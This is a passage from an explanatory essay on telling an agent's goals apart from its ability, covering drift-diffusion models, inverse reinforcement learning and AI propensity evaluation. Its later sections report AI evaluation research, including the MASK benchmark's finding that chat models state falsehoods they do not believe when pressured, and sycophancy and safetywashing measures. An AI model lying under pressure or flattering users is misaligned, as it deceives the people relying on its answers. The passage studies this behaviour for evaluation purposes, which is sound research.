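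These results do not rule out that random answers distorted findings from the older choice lists. Random answers can make people look cautious on a list, but not when there are two options and a benchmark of 50%, because then they pull the average towards the benchmark. Bernheim and colleagues also studied general risk aversion and how it changes when all the probabilities shrink, not the fourfold pattern itself. Their evidence most strongly supports the narrower point that people can behave alike in two tasks because they have mistaken one for the other.

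Asking participants how confident they are doesn't separate taste from error either, because low confidence often means that someone has knowingly taken a chance. Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they were less than fully confident in a choice between gambles. In half the cases, the most important reason was that the chosen option was risky. In only 22%, the most important reason implied that a better decision was possible.

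### What response times add

A quick, careless person and a slow person who finds the task hard may both make many errors. Their choices can look the same, but their response times differ. The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff developed in the 1970s to explain memory experiments, uses both choices and response times.

In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until it favours one of them strongly enough. The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which the evidence moves towards the better option. The boundary separation, a, is the distance between the two levels of evidence at which the person decides. The drift rate represents the quality of the evidence, which depends largely on ability. The boundary separation represents how cautiously the person decides, which is a matter of style and is not directly related to disliking risk.

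If the person starts halfway between the boundaries and the noise has a standard size of 1, the probability of choosing the better option is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−av))

and the average time taken to decide is

T = (a / 2v) × (1 − e^(−av)) / (1 + e^(−av))

Suppose a careful person has a = 2 and v = 1, while a quick-witted but hasty person has a = 1 and v = 2. The product av is 2 for both, so both choose the better option 88% of the time, but the careful person takes 0.76 seconds on average and the hasty one 0.19.

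The log-odds of choosing the better option are av. If the drift v is proportional to the difference in value between the options, with a factor κ (kappa), then choice precision is a × κ. A softmax fitted to choices alone can estimate only this product, so it cannot show whether someone is precise because they see differences clearly (high κ) or because they take their time (high a).

Response times also include the time needed to read the options and press a button. If the hasty person spends 0.57 seconds longer on these steps, both people have the same average response time as well as the same accuracy. The spread of their response times can still distinguish them. If reading and pressing take each person the same time on every choice, the standard deviation is 0.58 seconds for the careful person and 0.15 for the hasty one. Researchers therefore fit the whole distribution of response times,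 not just the average.

### When the parameters can be recovered

To test whether an experiment can recover a and v, researchers simulate decisions with known values of both and fit the model to the simulated data. Recovery works best with many decisions per person, a range of difficulty, enough errors to estimate accuracy, and boundaries that stay fixed during the task. Researchers can also check the parameters by changing the experiment. Asking people to hurry should mainly reduce a, and making the options harder to compare should mainly reduce v.

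The parameters are harder to separate when people make almost no errors. A product av of 6 gives 99.75% accuracy and a product of 8 gives 99.97%, so 100 decisions would probably contain no errors in either case. The estimates then depend almost entirely on the response times, where a few lapses of attention can make a person look more cautious. With few decisions, extra time spent reading and pressing can be mistaken for a wider boundary, or the reverse.

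More data does not remove the last ambiguity, because doubling the drift, the boundary separation and the noise together leaves every choice and response time unchanged. Researchers therefore have to fix one of the three, usually the noise. Suppose two people have the same drift and boundaries, but the second has half as much noise. A model that sets both people's noise to 1 will give the second person twice the drift and twice the boundary separation, so part of that person's greater ability will look like greater caution.

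With gambles, taste also affects the drift, since it determines which option is better for that person and by how much. Response times can help estimate this taste, because people are slowest when the options are about equally attractive and the drift is therefore close to zero. For the careful person above, the average decision time would rise from 0.76 seconds to 1 second. Someone whose taste implies two safe choices on the first Danish list should therefore slow down around the second and third rows, even if errors blur the point at which they switch. To see this, experimenters have to present the rows one at a time and record how long each choice takes.

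A person may also lean towards safety before looking at the options. The model represents this by moving the starting point towards the safe option's boundary. This shift mainly produces quick safe choices, while a real dislike of risk changes the drift and affects slow choices too. Separating the two requires enough quick and slow decisions.

Researchers have started to apply the model to complicated gambles. *Analyzing the Impact of Choice Complexity on Risky Choices* varies the probabilities, the payments and the number of possible outcomes, and reports effects on response times, consistency and risk-taking. In such experiments, a low drift rate may mean that someone cannot compare the gambles, isn't trying, or finds them about equally attractive.

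Response times also cannot show that someone has misunderstood the task. A participant who mistakes a mirror for a gamble may evaluate it quickly and consistently, with a high drift rate towards the wrong answer. A researcher using the model would take this as good evidence of the person's preferences, even though the person misunderstood what was on offer.

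## How can an observer tell what an agent wants from what it can do?

An observer can separate what an agent wants from what it can do only by assuming something about how the agent turns its goals into actions, for example that people avoid needless effort, or that all skilled people agree on what to do. The observer cannot confirm such an assumption from the behaviour, because any behaviour fits many combinations of goal and ability, and the simplest combination may not be the right one.

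### A player who keeps losing

Someone who loses every game of chess may be a weak player who wants to win, or a strong player who wants to lose, like a parent who lets a child win.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the general form of this problem. It belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers an agent's goals from its observed actions. They divide an agent into two parts. The reward function, R, gives a number for how desirable each action is to the agent in each situation. The planner, p, turns the reward function into a policy, a rule that determines what the agent does in every situation. The observer sees the policy, π, and looks for a pair that would produce it:

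p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. A chess player with this planner would make the same moves whether they wanted to win or lose, so no behaviour rules out any goal.

The theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the player would do in every possible situation, so watching more games would not help. Asking the player what they want would not help either, because their answer is another action, and for any goal, some planner would give that same answer.

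This is a problem for anyone who wants to help the agent. A coach who teaches a player to win will do harm if the player wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the helper does, there is a possible goal under which the outcome falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall. If the player wants either to win or to lose, a coach who tosses a coin to decide which to help with falls short by exactly half the largest possible amount on average.

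The hardest pair to dismiss is the true one with everything reversed. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define an opposite planner, −p, which treats each reward function the way p treats its negative. It follows that

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Suppose a player can choose between moves that give a 60%, 50% or 10% chance of winning. The 10% move is the worst choice for someone who wants to win and the best for someone who wants to lose. If the player picks the 50% move, they are mediocre under either goal.

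The softmax model has the same ambiguity. An observer can infer only the product of precision and value from choices, so the model predicts the same choices if both signs are reversed. Economists require precision to be positive, which assumes that people are more likely to choose options they value more. Almost everyone would accept this assumption, but an observer can't prove it from choices alone.

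### Is the simplest explanation the right one?

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this preference would pick out an agent's true goal. They measured the complexity of each pair of a goal and a rule for turning goals into actions by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Three pairs fit any behaviour and explain nothing:

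- The agent has no goals, and its planner produces π regardless.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does. Its reward is 1 for each action it takes and 0 for every other action, and it always picks the highest reward.
- The agent wants to avoid exactly what it does, and always picks the lowest reward.

A program for the policy needs only a few more lines to produce any of these empty pairs. The true pair cannot be much shorter than the policy's program, because running its planner on its reward function also produces the policy. Suppose the shortest program for the policy has 10,000 characters, and that building an empty pair from it, or running a planner on a reward function, takes another 100. The empty pairs then need at most 10,100 characters, and the true pair needs at least 9,900. A preference for short programs can therefore favour the true pair only slightly.

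It cannot reject the reversed pair either, since that adds only two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the true pair is much longer than the empty ones, because it would have to specify the strength of every human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes change their minds. If the true pair contains all this information, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong explanations.

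These results depend on the computer language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character program, so the argument covers only languages in which basic steps, such as reversing a sign, are short. Two obvious repairs fail. Penalising slow programs does not remove the empty explanations. Requiring the goal and the planner to be about equally complex removes those three, but it leaves others that divide the complexity more evenly.

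People routinely judge one another's goals, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they reason. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few simple ones will be enough for an observer to infer the rest from data.

Looking inside the agent may help. In one example, Alice has a full house at poker and must decide whether to call Bob's bet. Only two cards would give Bob a better hand, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob is probably bluffing. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the cards. Each goal leads to the same action through a different calculation. An observer who could read Alice's calculation, and knew what each part of it represented, could tell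 which goal it served. Such a reading is difficult to get from a human brain, and it requires assumptions of its own.

### What remains unclear about a perfectly rational agent

Separating what an agent wants from what it can do is much easier when the observer knows that the agent is perfectly rational. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the remaining ambiguity into two kinds.

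Amin and Singh call one kind of ambiguity representational. Suppose an agent's rewards for reaching four places are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An agent with the new rewards behaves identically in every environment, so only the units have changed. Amin and Singh also include here the agent that wants nothing in particular, because such an agent could do anything.

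Amin and Singh call the other kind of ambiguity experimental. Suppose a mouse always eats the cheese near the entrance of a maze and never the chocolate at the far end. It may prefer cheese, or it may prefer chocolate but not enough to make the longer trip. The experimenter can find out which by moving the chocolate closer. They prove that an observer who designs the environments can remove all the experimental ambiguity with a small number of them.

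Moving the chocolate works because the experimenter assumes the mouse heads for what it likes. A mouse that had the opposite tastes and always headed for what it disliked would behave exactly like this one in every maze.

Real agents make mistakes, which can make their goals easier to infer. A perfect agent always takes the best action, so its choices don't show whether the alternatives were slightly worse or terrible. An agent that follows the softmax model takes slightly worse actions more often than terrible ones. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that fully observing such an agent's choices reveals how it would rank every possible policy in the environment where it was observed. A perfect agent's choices generally reveal only which policies are best.

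This ranking may not hold in a new environment. Skalse and Abate show that even a small change in the consequences of actions, or in how much weight the agent must give to the future, can leave the inferred reward function as wrong as their measure allows.

They also show that an observer who assumes the wrong precision in the softmax model still ranks policies correctly, because the mistake multiplies every value by the same number. Any other mismatch between the agent and the model can make the ranking wrong. For example, the agent's precision must be the same in every situation, which is not true of a chess player who is careful in endgames but careless in the opening.

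An observer who only needs to know what is best for the agent can relax this condition. The agent then only has to take the best action more often than any other in each situation, and its precision can vary. Many human mistakes violate even this weaker condition. If a player falls into the same trap nine times out of ten, an observer who relies on the condition will wrongly infer that the player prefers the trap.

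One response is to learn the planner from data instead of assuming a softmax. Skalse and Abate note that a 2019 attempt to learn the planner and the reward function in separate steps ran into significant practical challenges. Learning the planner first also requires some tasks where the observer already knows what the agent wants.

### Judging a goal by the effort it takes

People seem to rely on a simple assumption when they judge one another. According to Jara-Ettinger (2016), in *The inner life of goals*, children build their everyday psychology on the idea that agents compare the rewards and costs of their options and choose the best balance. Jara-Ettinger calls this the naive utility calculus:

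utility = reward − cost

Some drivers cannot parallel park, so they use a distant, half-empty lot. Their choice shows only that they mind the walk less than they would mind parking at the roadside, not how much they mind either one.

Suppose one day there is a long, easy space at the roadside, so m is close to zero. If the driver takes it, they dislike the walk, and their usual reason for using the lot must be that roadside parking is hard for them. If they still use the lot, they probably enjoy walking. The observer can separate taste from ability because the difficulty of parking changed while the driver's feelings about walking, by assumption, did not.

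Even infants seem to reason in a similar way. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* reviews evidence that three-month-olds seem surprised, judging by how long they look, when an agent makes a detour instead of going straight to its goal. Liu and colleagues (2017) found that ten-month-olds can also work out how much an agent values a goal from how much effort it makes to reach it, for example from the steepness of the hills it is willing to climb.

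*The naïve utility calculus* tested a model that infers an agent's costs and rewards together from the path it takes. The model starts with many possible combinations of costs and rewards, and gives more weight to those that would make the path a good choice. It matched adults' judgements better than a model that inferred only the agent's goal.

This is evidence of how people judge others, not of whether their judgements are right. The agent may take a detour because it doesn't know about a shorter path, or out of habit. An observer who assumes it weighed the options will conclude that it had a reason for the detour.

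The effort an action takes also depends on the agent's ability. A steep hill takes more effort for a weak climber than a strong one, so the same climb is better evidence of desire in the weak climber. If the observer wrongly assumes the hill is equally hard for everyone, they will overestimate how much the strong climber wants to reach the top. Seeing the climber on several hills, or knowing how fit they are, would help correct this.

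### Learning a goal from a failed attempt

The naive utility calculus assumes that agents choose well, so it has trouble with people who try to reach a goal and fail. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes that agents plan only a little way ahead. The agent searches possible sequences of actions until it reaches a limit, follows the most promising partial plan, then plans again.

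The budget is the number of situations the agent considers before it acts. It varies at random from one round of planning to the next, averaging 38 in the standard setting. The search is also partly random, so the agent may overlook a good option even when its budget is large enough to find it.

To infer a goal, the program starts with a list of possible goals and simulates ten agents pursuing each one. Whenever the real agent moves, the program raises the weight of the simulated agents that planned the same move and lowers the weight of the others. Simulated agents that have reached the end of their plans make new ones. The probability of a goal is the combined weight of the agents pursuing it.

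One test uses a maze with locked doors, three coloured gems, and keys that each open one door. In one example, the agent picks up a key and uses it on the first of the doors that block the way to the blue gem. This gets it closer, but it should have collected two other keys first, and now it can never reach the gem. The program correctly infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because an agent with limited planning could easily make this mistake.

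Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their program with one that uses a softmax, in which the agent knows the best route but sometimes takes a wrong step by accident. In the softmax model, if each step has a 10% chance of being wrong, the probability of five wrong steps in a row is 1 in 100,000. In their program, if the agent has a 10% chance of making a bad plan, that one plan can produce all five wrong steps.

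Eight people also guessed the agent's goal at several points along ten paths, six of which were inefficient or ended in failure. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the new program's estimates and at 0.51 with the softmax program's. In one case, the agent went the wrong way and then turned back. People's judgements and the new program's estimates changed in response, but the softmax program still favoured the original goal because it assigned a fairly high probability to undoing a step by accident.

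The new program was not always more accurate. After three-quarters of each path in the maze, it ranked the true goal first 74% of the time, compared with 80% for a softmax program that had seen the complete paths in advance. Seeing the paths in advance is an unrealistic advantage, but the result shows that agreeing with people is not the same as finding the right goal.

Separating what an agent wants from what it can do depends on knowing roughly how the agent plans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested this by applying their program to agents that planned differently from how the program assumes. The table shows how often it ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the path, in the maze and in a task where the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words.

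| Source of the behaviour | Maze (3 goals) | Blocks (5 goals) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that plan as the program assumes | 73% | 87% |
| Agents with a much smaller budget (8 on average) | 53% | 70% |
| Agents that judge distance to the goal differently | 90% | 43% |
| Agents that follow a softmax | 58% | 82% |
| Perfect agents | 80% | 80% |
| Five people | 79% | 73% |

All the results are better than guessing, which would give 33% and 20%. In the maze, the agents that didn't judge distance as the program assumed were better at it, and their goals were easier to infer. In the blocks task, such agents were worse at judging distance than the program assumed, and accuracy fell by half. Some of the fall may be because such erratic behaviour reveals little about any goal.

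The program also assumes that the agent has one of the goals on its list. In the maze, each of these goals is to get a particular gem. An agent that wasted its keys on purpose would be playing well, but the program would classify it as a poor planner looking for a gem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that people can pursue an unlimited number of goals, many of which are only steps towards something else.

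### Estimating how far ahead an agent looks

The planning budget can be a measure of skill. Suppose a chess move wins a pawn within two plies but loses the queen within four. A player who looks two plies ahead will take the pawn, while one who looks four ahead will leave it. A softmax over the true values of the moves can explain the first player's blunder only with a low precision, which would imply that they leave the queen where the opponent can take it immediately about as often as they fall into the trap. A limited search explains why they fall into the trap but don't make the cruder mistake.

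Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimate such budgets from behaviour. Each agent has its own range of budgets, and the probability of an action is an average over them:

P(action) = sum over budgets b of P(b) × P(action given b and the agent's goals)

A player might look two plies ahead on 30% of moves and four plies ahead on the other 70%. If they would take a pawn 90% of the time after the shorter search and 5% of the time after the longer one, they will take it 30.5% of the time overall. Fitting the model means finding the goals and search budgets that make the observed actions most probable. Jacob and colleagues keep the calculation manageable by using search methods that can stop at any time and still give an answer, so one long search also gives the answers for all the smaller budgets.

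An agent's goals and its search budget affect its behaviour differently when the difficulty of the search changes. Jacob and colleagues give the example of an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. When the route to the orange star is no longer than before but harder to find, the agent goes to the blue one. A limited search budget can explain this change, but a softmax over the routes' true values cannot.

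Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on artificial agents in mazes with five exits of different value. The agents could look 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method predicted 44% of their next moves correctly, compared with 20% for a softmax model. It recovered these limits almost perfectly, and Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to its estimates of what the exits were worth. So the method inferred the agents' abilities more accurately than their preferences, even though the agents behaved exactly as the model assumed.

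In the chess test, Jacob and colleagues trained a network on about 6 million moves from human games to suggest moves and evaluate positions, then used it to guide a search. They used a smaller set of about 75,000 moves to estimate which search length best predicted the moves of players in each rating group.

| Method | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Network without search | 42.06% |
| The same search length for everyone | 43.64% |
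| Reliance on the search varies by rating | 43.77% |
| Search length varies by rating | 44.17% |

Estimating search lengths improves accuracy only slightly. The estimates themselves are more informative, since they rise with the player's rating and the time available. They also rise with the opponent's rating, which may mean that people think harder against strong opponents. But chess websites usually pair players of similar strength, so the player's own rating could explain this too.

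The chess experiment does not separate goals from ability, however, because it assumes that everyone wants only to win. Jacob and colleagues first fitted the network's evaluations using all the players, then kept them fixed while estimating the search lengths. If a strong player likes sacrifices that a long search would reject, the model can explain those moves only by a shorter search, even though they reflect the player's taste.

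A low budget, like low precision, can also reflect a lack of effort. Response times might help distinguish this from a lack of ability, as they do in the drift-diffusion model.

Jacob and colleagues found a similar pattern in a game where one person describes a colour and another has to pick it out. In the model, speakers in the weakest pairs simply name the colour, while those in stronger pairs sometimes also consider how the listener will interpret the name. But the model's predictions were only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than those of a softmax version, which is very weak evidence for this explanation over random error.

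### Comparing many people who do the same task

If many people attempt the same task, an observer can assume that what they have in common is the goal, or the right way to reach it. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that there is one best policy and that everybody follows it to some extent. In a situation with N possible actions,

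P(action) = ρ × P(action under the best policy) + (1 − ρ) / N

Here ρ is the person's expertise, which ranges from 0 for someone who acts at random to 1 for someone who always follows the best policy. The program estimates the best policy and everyone's expertise together. When a person's actions often match the current estimate of the best policy, the program raises its estimate of their expertise and gives their actions more weight in the next estimate of the policy. Schrum and colleagues' SAIL uses a similar blend, but it replaces random actions with novice behaviour and uses known examples of expert behaviour.

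The method works well when its assumption holds. In a simulated obstacle-avoidance task, Beliaev and colleagues combined one agent that was almost always right with nine that acted almost at random. Imitating all ten equally earned an average reward of 0.18, while estimating their expertise raised it to 0.91. In another experiment, three agents were each expert at a different task and nearly random at the other two. Because the program let expertise depend on the situation as well as the agent, it could combine their skills, and it scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best of the three.

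They also tried the program on human chess endgames with only kings and pawns. They sorted players into five groups by rating but did not give the program the ratings. Its estimates of expertise, from the weakest group to the strongest, were 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329. The order is correct, but the top two estimates are practically identical.

Even if the assumption is true, the best policy can be ambiguous. Suppose everyone chooses action A 70% of the time and action B 30% of the time. They may all be experts at a task where the best policy is that exact mix. Or the best policy may be to always choose A, and everyone has an expertise of 0.4. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the program can find the right answer if it knows which skills each situation requires, and if the situations overlap enough in those skills. A person's expertise in one situation then limits what their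 expertise can be in others.

If there are several good ways to act, the method wrongly counts style as a lack of skill. Suppose castling kingside and castling queenside are equally good in a certain chess position. Nine players always castle kingside and a tenth always castles queenside. If the program compares only these two moves, the best-fitting explanation is that castling kingside is the best policy, the nine are experts, and the tenth has an expertise of zero.

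The program would do the same calculation if castling kingside were a mistake that nine of the players made and the tenth avoided, so it would give the best player the lowest score. Data from many other positions would reduce this error only if the tenth player usually agreed with the others.

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, make the opposite assumption, that everyone is good at the task and differs in taste. They divide each person's reward function into a shared part and a personal part:

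personal reward function = shared task reward + α × personal strategy reward

The program learns the shared and personal parts by finding rewards that would lead to the observed behaviour. It also keeps the personal parts as small as possible, so anything people have in common goes into the shared part. If three drivers value speed at 2, 3 and 4, the shared value is 3 and the personal differences are −1, 0 and 1.

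Chen and colleagues tested this on 20 artificial strategies for balancing a pole on a cart, and on two ways of moving a one-legged robot forward, hopping and crawling. Across runs of varying quality, the inferred task reward had a correlation with the true one of 0.998 for the pole and 0.943 for the robot, compared with 0.51 and 0.89 for an established method that infers a single reward function for all strategies. For the pole, the inferred strategy rewards also matched the true ones better than those the established method inferred from each strategy separately (0.78 against 0.64), though the difference was only just statistically significant.

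In one test, ten students guided a robot arm through three table tennis strokes: push, slice and topspin. After 30 minutes of training on each, the robot hit 83% of the balls and reproduced the differences between the strokes. With topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90% of the balls. But the students had been told which stroke to play, and Chen and colleagues kept only the attempts that returned the ball and closely resembled that stroke, which removed most differences in skill before the program began. They also told the program which stroke each attempt used.

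If players differ in ability, the program would mistake a consistent weakness for a strategy. If someone avoids forehands because they usually miss them, the program will infer a personal reward for backhands. Chen and colleagues write that tennis players choose strategies based on how their skills compare with the opponent's, so what the researchers call a preference may partly reflect ability. The program also misses any preference that all players share, because it includes that preference in the task reward. A rating-conditioned base model similarly absorbs the style that players of the same strength have in common.

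*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) uses nearly the same formula as Chen and colleagues, in which each person acts on a shared reward plus a personal deviation, with a separate precision for random errors. But it interprets the deviation as the person's mistake about the true reward. Suppose a racing driver brakes earlier than everyone else on every lap. Under Chen and colleagues' interpretation, the driver likes to be careful, while under the later one, the driver underestimates how much time early braking loses. Both models can fit the laps equally well. Showing the driver the lost time and watching whether they brake later would help to decide between them, if the observer assumes that the driver understands the information and will act on it.

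## Does an AI system's behaviour show its disposition or its ability?

An AI system's behaviour can show either its disposition or its ability, and a single test score usually mixes the two. An AI model that gives a false answer may lack the correct information, or may have it and still answer differently. A model that does no harm in a test may have no tendency to cause harm, or may be unable to. AI evaluators call what a system can do its capability and what it tends to do its propensity. They have an advantage over chess researchers because they can put the same model in the same situation many times and change one sentence of the prompt.

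### Safety scores that follow ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far common safety benchmarks track general ability. They used principal component analysis, as the Go study of move patterns did, to reduce 26 chat models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics to one capability score per model. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark results. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and the scores on each safety benchmark. This correlation compares two rankings, and runs from 100% when they are identical to −100% when one reverses the other.

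| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Does little harm in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

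For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. ETHICS therefore ranks models much as a test of general ability would. It measures whether a model can recognise the right thing to do, not whether the model acts on it. A developer could train a larger model, see the ETHICS score rise and announce an improvement in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

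The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. Suppose one forecaster always says 60% and is right 60% of the time, while another always says 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning their confidence matches their results. But the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome (lower is better), is 0.24 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a direct measure of calibration error.

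The test resembles probing a player vector for rating leakage, and a high correlation is ambiguous in the same way. The companies with the strongest models may also do the most safety training, so a benchmark could measure real safety and still correlate with capability. A low correlation may mean only that the benchmark is noisy. A strongly negative correlation, as for sycophancy, doesn't show that the benchmark is independent of ability either, since working out what a user wants to hear takes some skill.

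### Asking for the belief before judging the statement

A test can also separate ability from disposition, as *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does for honesty. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer, such as the 2020 US poverty rate of 11.4%. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to state something false, for example by asking for invented statistics or disinformation.

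The researchers also ask the model about the fact three times without pressure, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. Another language model extracts the claim from each reply. A program then measures accuracy by checking whether the belief matches the truth, and honesty by checking whether the statement under pressure matches the belief. If the true poverty rate was 11.4%, a model that believes it was 15% and says so under pressure is inaccurate but honest, while one that believes it was 11.4% and says 4% is accurate but lying.

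Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Among 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (correlation 87.3%), while the honesty score fell (−59.9%). These models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems.

The fall in honesty may partly reflect ability. The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, and a model counts as lying only when it contradicts a consistent belief. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs about 40% of the facts, a large one has them about 90%, and both contradict half of their beliefs under pressure. The small model lies in 20% of examples and the large one in 45%, so their honesty scores are 80% and 55%, although they are equally willing to lie. Ren and colleagues found that larger models gave consistent answers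 more often. Counting only the examples where a model has a belief would remove this effect. Ren and colleagues do this in a separate analysis and find that models that value honesty more in their choices lie less.

One of the six kinds of pressure prompt described in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) gives the model the facts privately and encourages it to tell the user something else, so a false answer is unlikely to come from ignorance. But a weak model might still look honest because it fails to notice the incentive to lie.

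### Is an elicited belief just more behaviour?

A model's answer to a neutral question is behaviour too, so the impossibility theorem for inferring goals applies to it. If a developer trained a model to deny a certain fact in every context, MASK would record the denial as an honest mistake.

Ren and colleagues define belief by consistency, so they don't need to settle whether a model believes things as a person does. They also checked their results by asking GPT-4o, after it had answered under pressure, whether its answer had been true. This question was meant to take the model out of any role it had been playing. Its replies agreed with MASK's verdict in 83.6% of clear cases. These replies are also behaviour, but they make some explanations less likely, because a model that answered at random would not agree with the verdicts so often.

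The objection is much stronger against a finding of honesty than against a finding of lying. A model that gives the right figure in a neutral setting and a wrong one under pressure can produce the right figure, so ignorance can't easily explain the wrong one, whatever a "belief" is. When the two answers match, the model may be honest, or it may be repeating the same falsehood. Extra questions make a falsehood harder to keep up, but a more capable model could still answer them consistently.

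Even a clear contradiction may come from following instructions. If a prompt tells a model to play a company spokesperson, the model may make a false statement as part of the role. When Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest, two Llama 2 models lied less often but did not stop.

### Measuring capability and propensity together

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put ability and propensity on scales that can predict success. In their model, more ability never lowers the chance of success, but too much or too little of a propensity can. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payoff, and a model can miss it by being too cautious or too reckless.

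Each question therefore has a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and the probability of success for a model with propensity θ (theta) is

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The number a sets how sharply success falls near the limits, and A makes the highest probability 1. For the gamble, the limits are −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With the paper's standard settings, a model at −1 succeeds every time, a model at 1 succeeds 54% of the time, and a very cautious model at 3 succeeds 4% of the time. If the upper limit is infinite, the formula becomes the usual curve for ability.

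To estimate propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues made sets of about 250 questions easy enough that lack of ability would rarely cause a wrong answer. They then used instructions to push 12 models towards or away from each of four propensities, including risk aversion and answering beyond one's knowledge. The estimates mostly shifted in the intended direction, but Llama 3.2 still seemed reluctant to answer beyond its knowledge when told to do so. The researchers could not tell whether it was resisting the instruction or unable to follow it, even though the test was designed to separate disposition from ability.

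They also tried to predict which of 360 harder questions each model would get right. Half had no answer in the accompanying passage, so the model had to say that it couldn't tell. Predictions based on each question's demands on 18 kinds of ability scored 0.676 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the question's demand for caution about one's own knowledge raised the score to 0.694. On six benchmarks not designed around any propensity, adding propensities raised the score by 0.019 when the benchmark being predicted was left out of training, and by almost nothing otherwise.

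The gains are small, but these tests are scored on right answers, which depend mostly on ability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks where an agent acts on its own. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), provides rubrics and question sets for measuring propensities this way. On the simplest reading, a model succeeds whenever its propensity lies between a question's limits. This holds only if ability and other propensities don't affect the answer.

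### Agents that rate each other

Language-model agents that work in teams also have to decide whether a partner is unhelpful or just incompetent. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026) had agents rate their partners from 1 to 7 on eight traits. Four of the traits, including trustworthiness, describe warmth, and the other four, including reliability, describe competence. The definitions separate warmth from competence, so ability means carrying out intended actions, whatever the intention. Each agent gives evidence for its ratings and consults the ratings when it next acts.

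The first test used two games with a scripted partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can gain by betraying the other. In the Stag Hunt, both players do best if they both cooperate, but either can take a smaller, safe payoff alone. The researchers set the probability that the partner would choose to cooperate and the probability that it would carry out its choice, so they knew its true warmth and competence.

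| Result over 50 rounds | Without ratings | With ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising cooperation, Prisoner's Dilemma (0 to 1) | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Recognising cooperation, Stag Hunt (0 to 1) | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Shortfall from the best payoff, Prisoner's Dilemma | 135% | 78% |
| Shortfall from the best payoff, Stag Hunt | 65% | 15% |

The games make the inference much easier than usual. The agent sees what its partner chose and, separately, whether the choice succeeded, so it has separate evidence of the partner's intention and ability.

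Abdurahman and colleagues then used four kinds of task that were more realistic: coding, research, bargaining and Werewolf, a game in which some players secretly work against the rest. Ratings by the model Qwen3-8B generally helped. They raised the Werewolf score of agents running on GPT-4o-mini from 25.3 to 36.5. GPT-4o-mini's own ratings, which were mostly bland and positive, raised it only to 29.5, not a significant improvement. In bargaining, GPT-4o-mini's coordination score fell from 77.5 to about 70 with either model's ratings.

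Useful ratings can improve coordination, but the main comparison is with agents that made no ratings, so it doesn't show whether rating warmth and competence separately works better than giving each partner one overall score.

### What does a low cheating rate mean?

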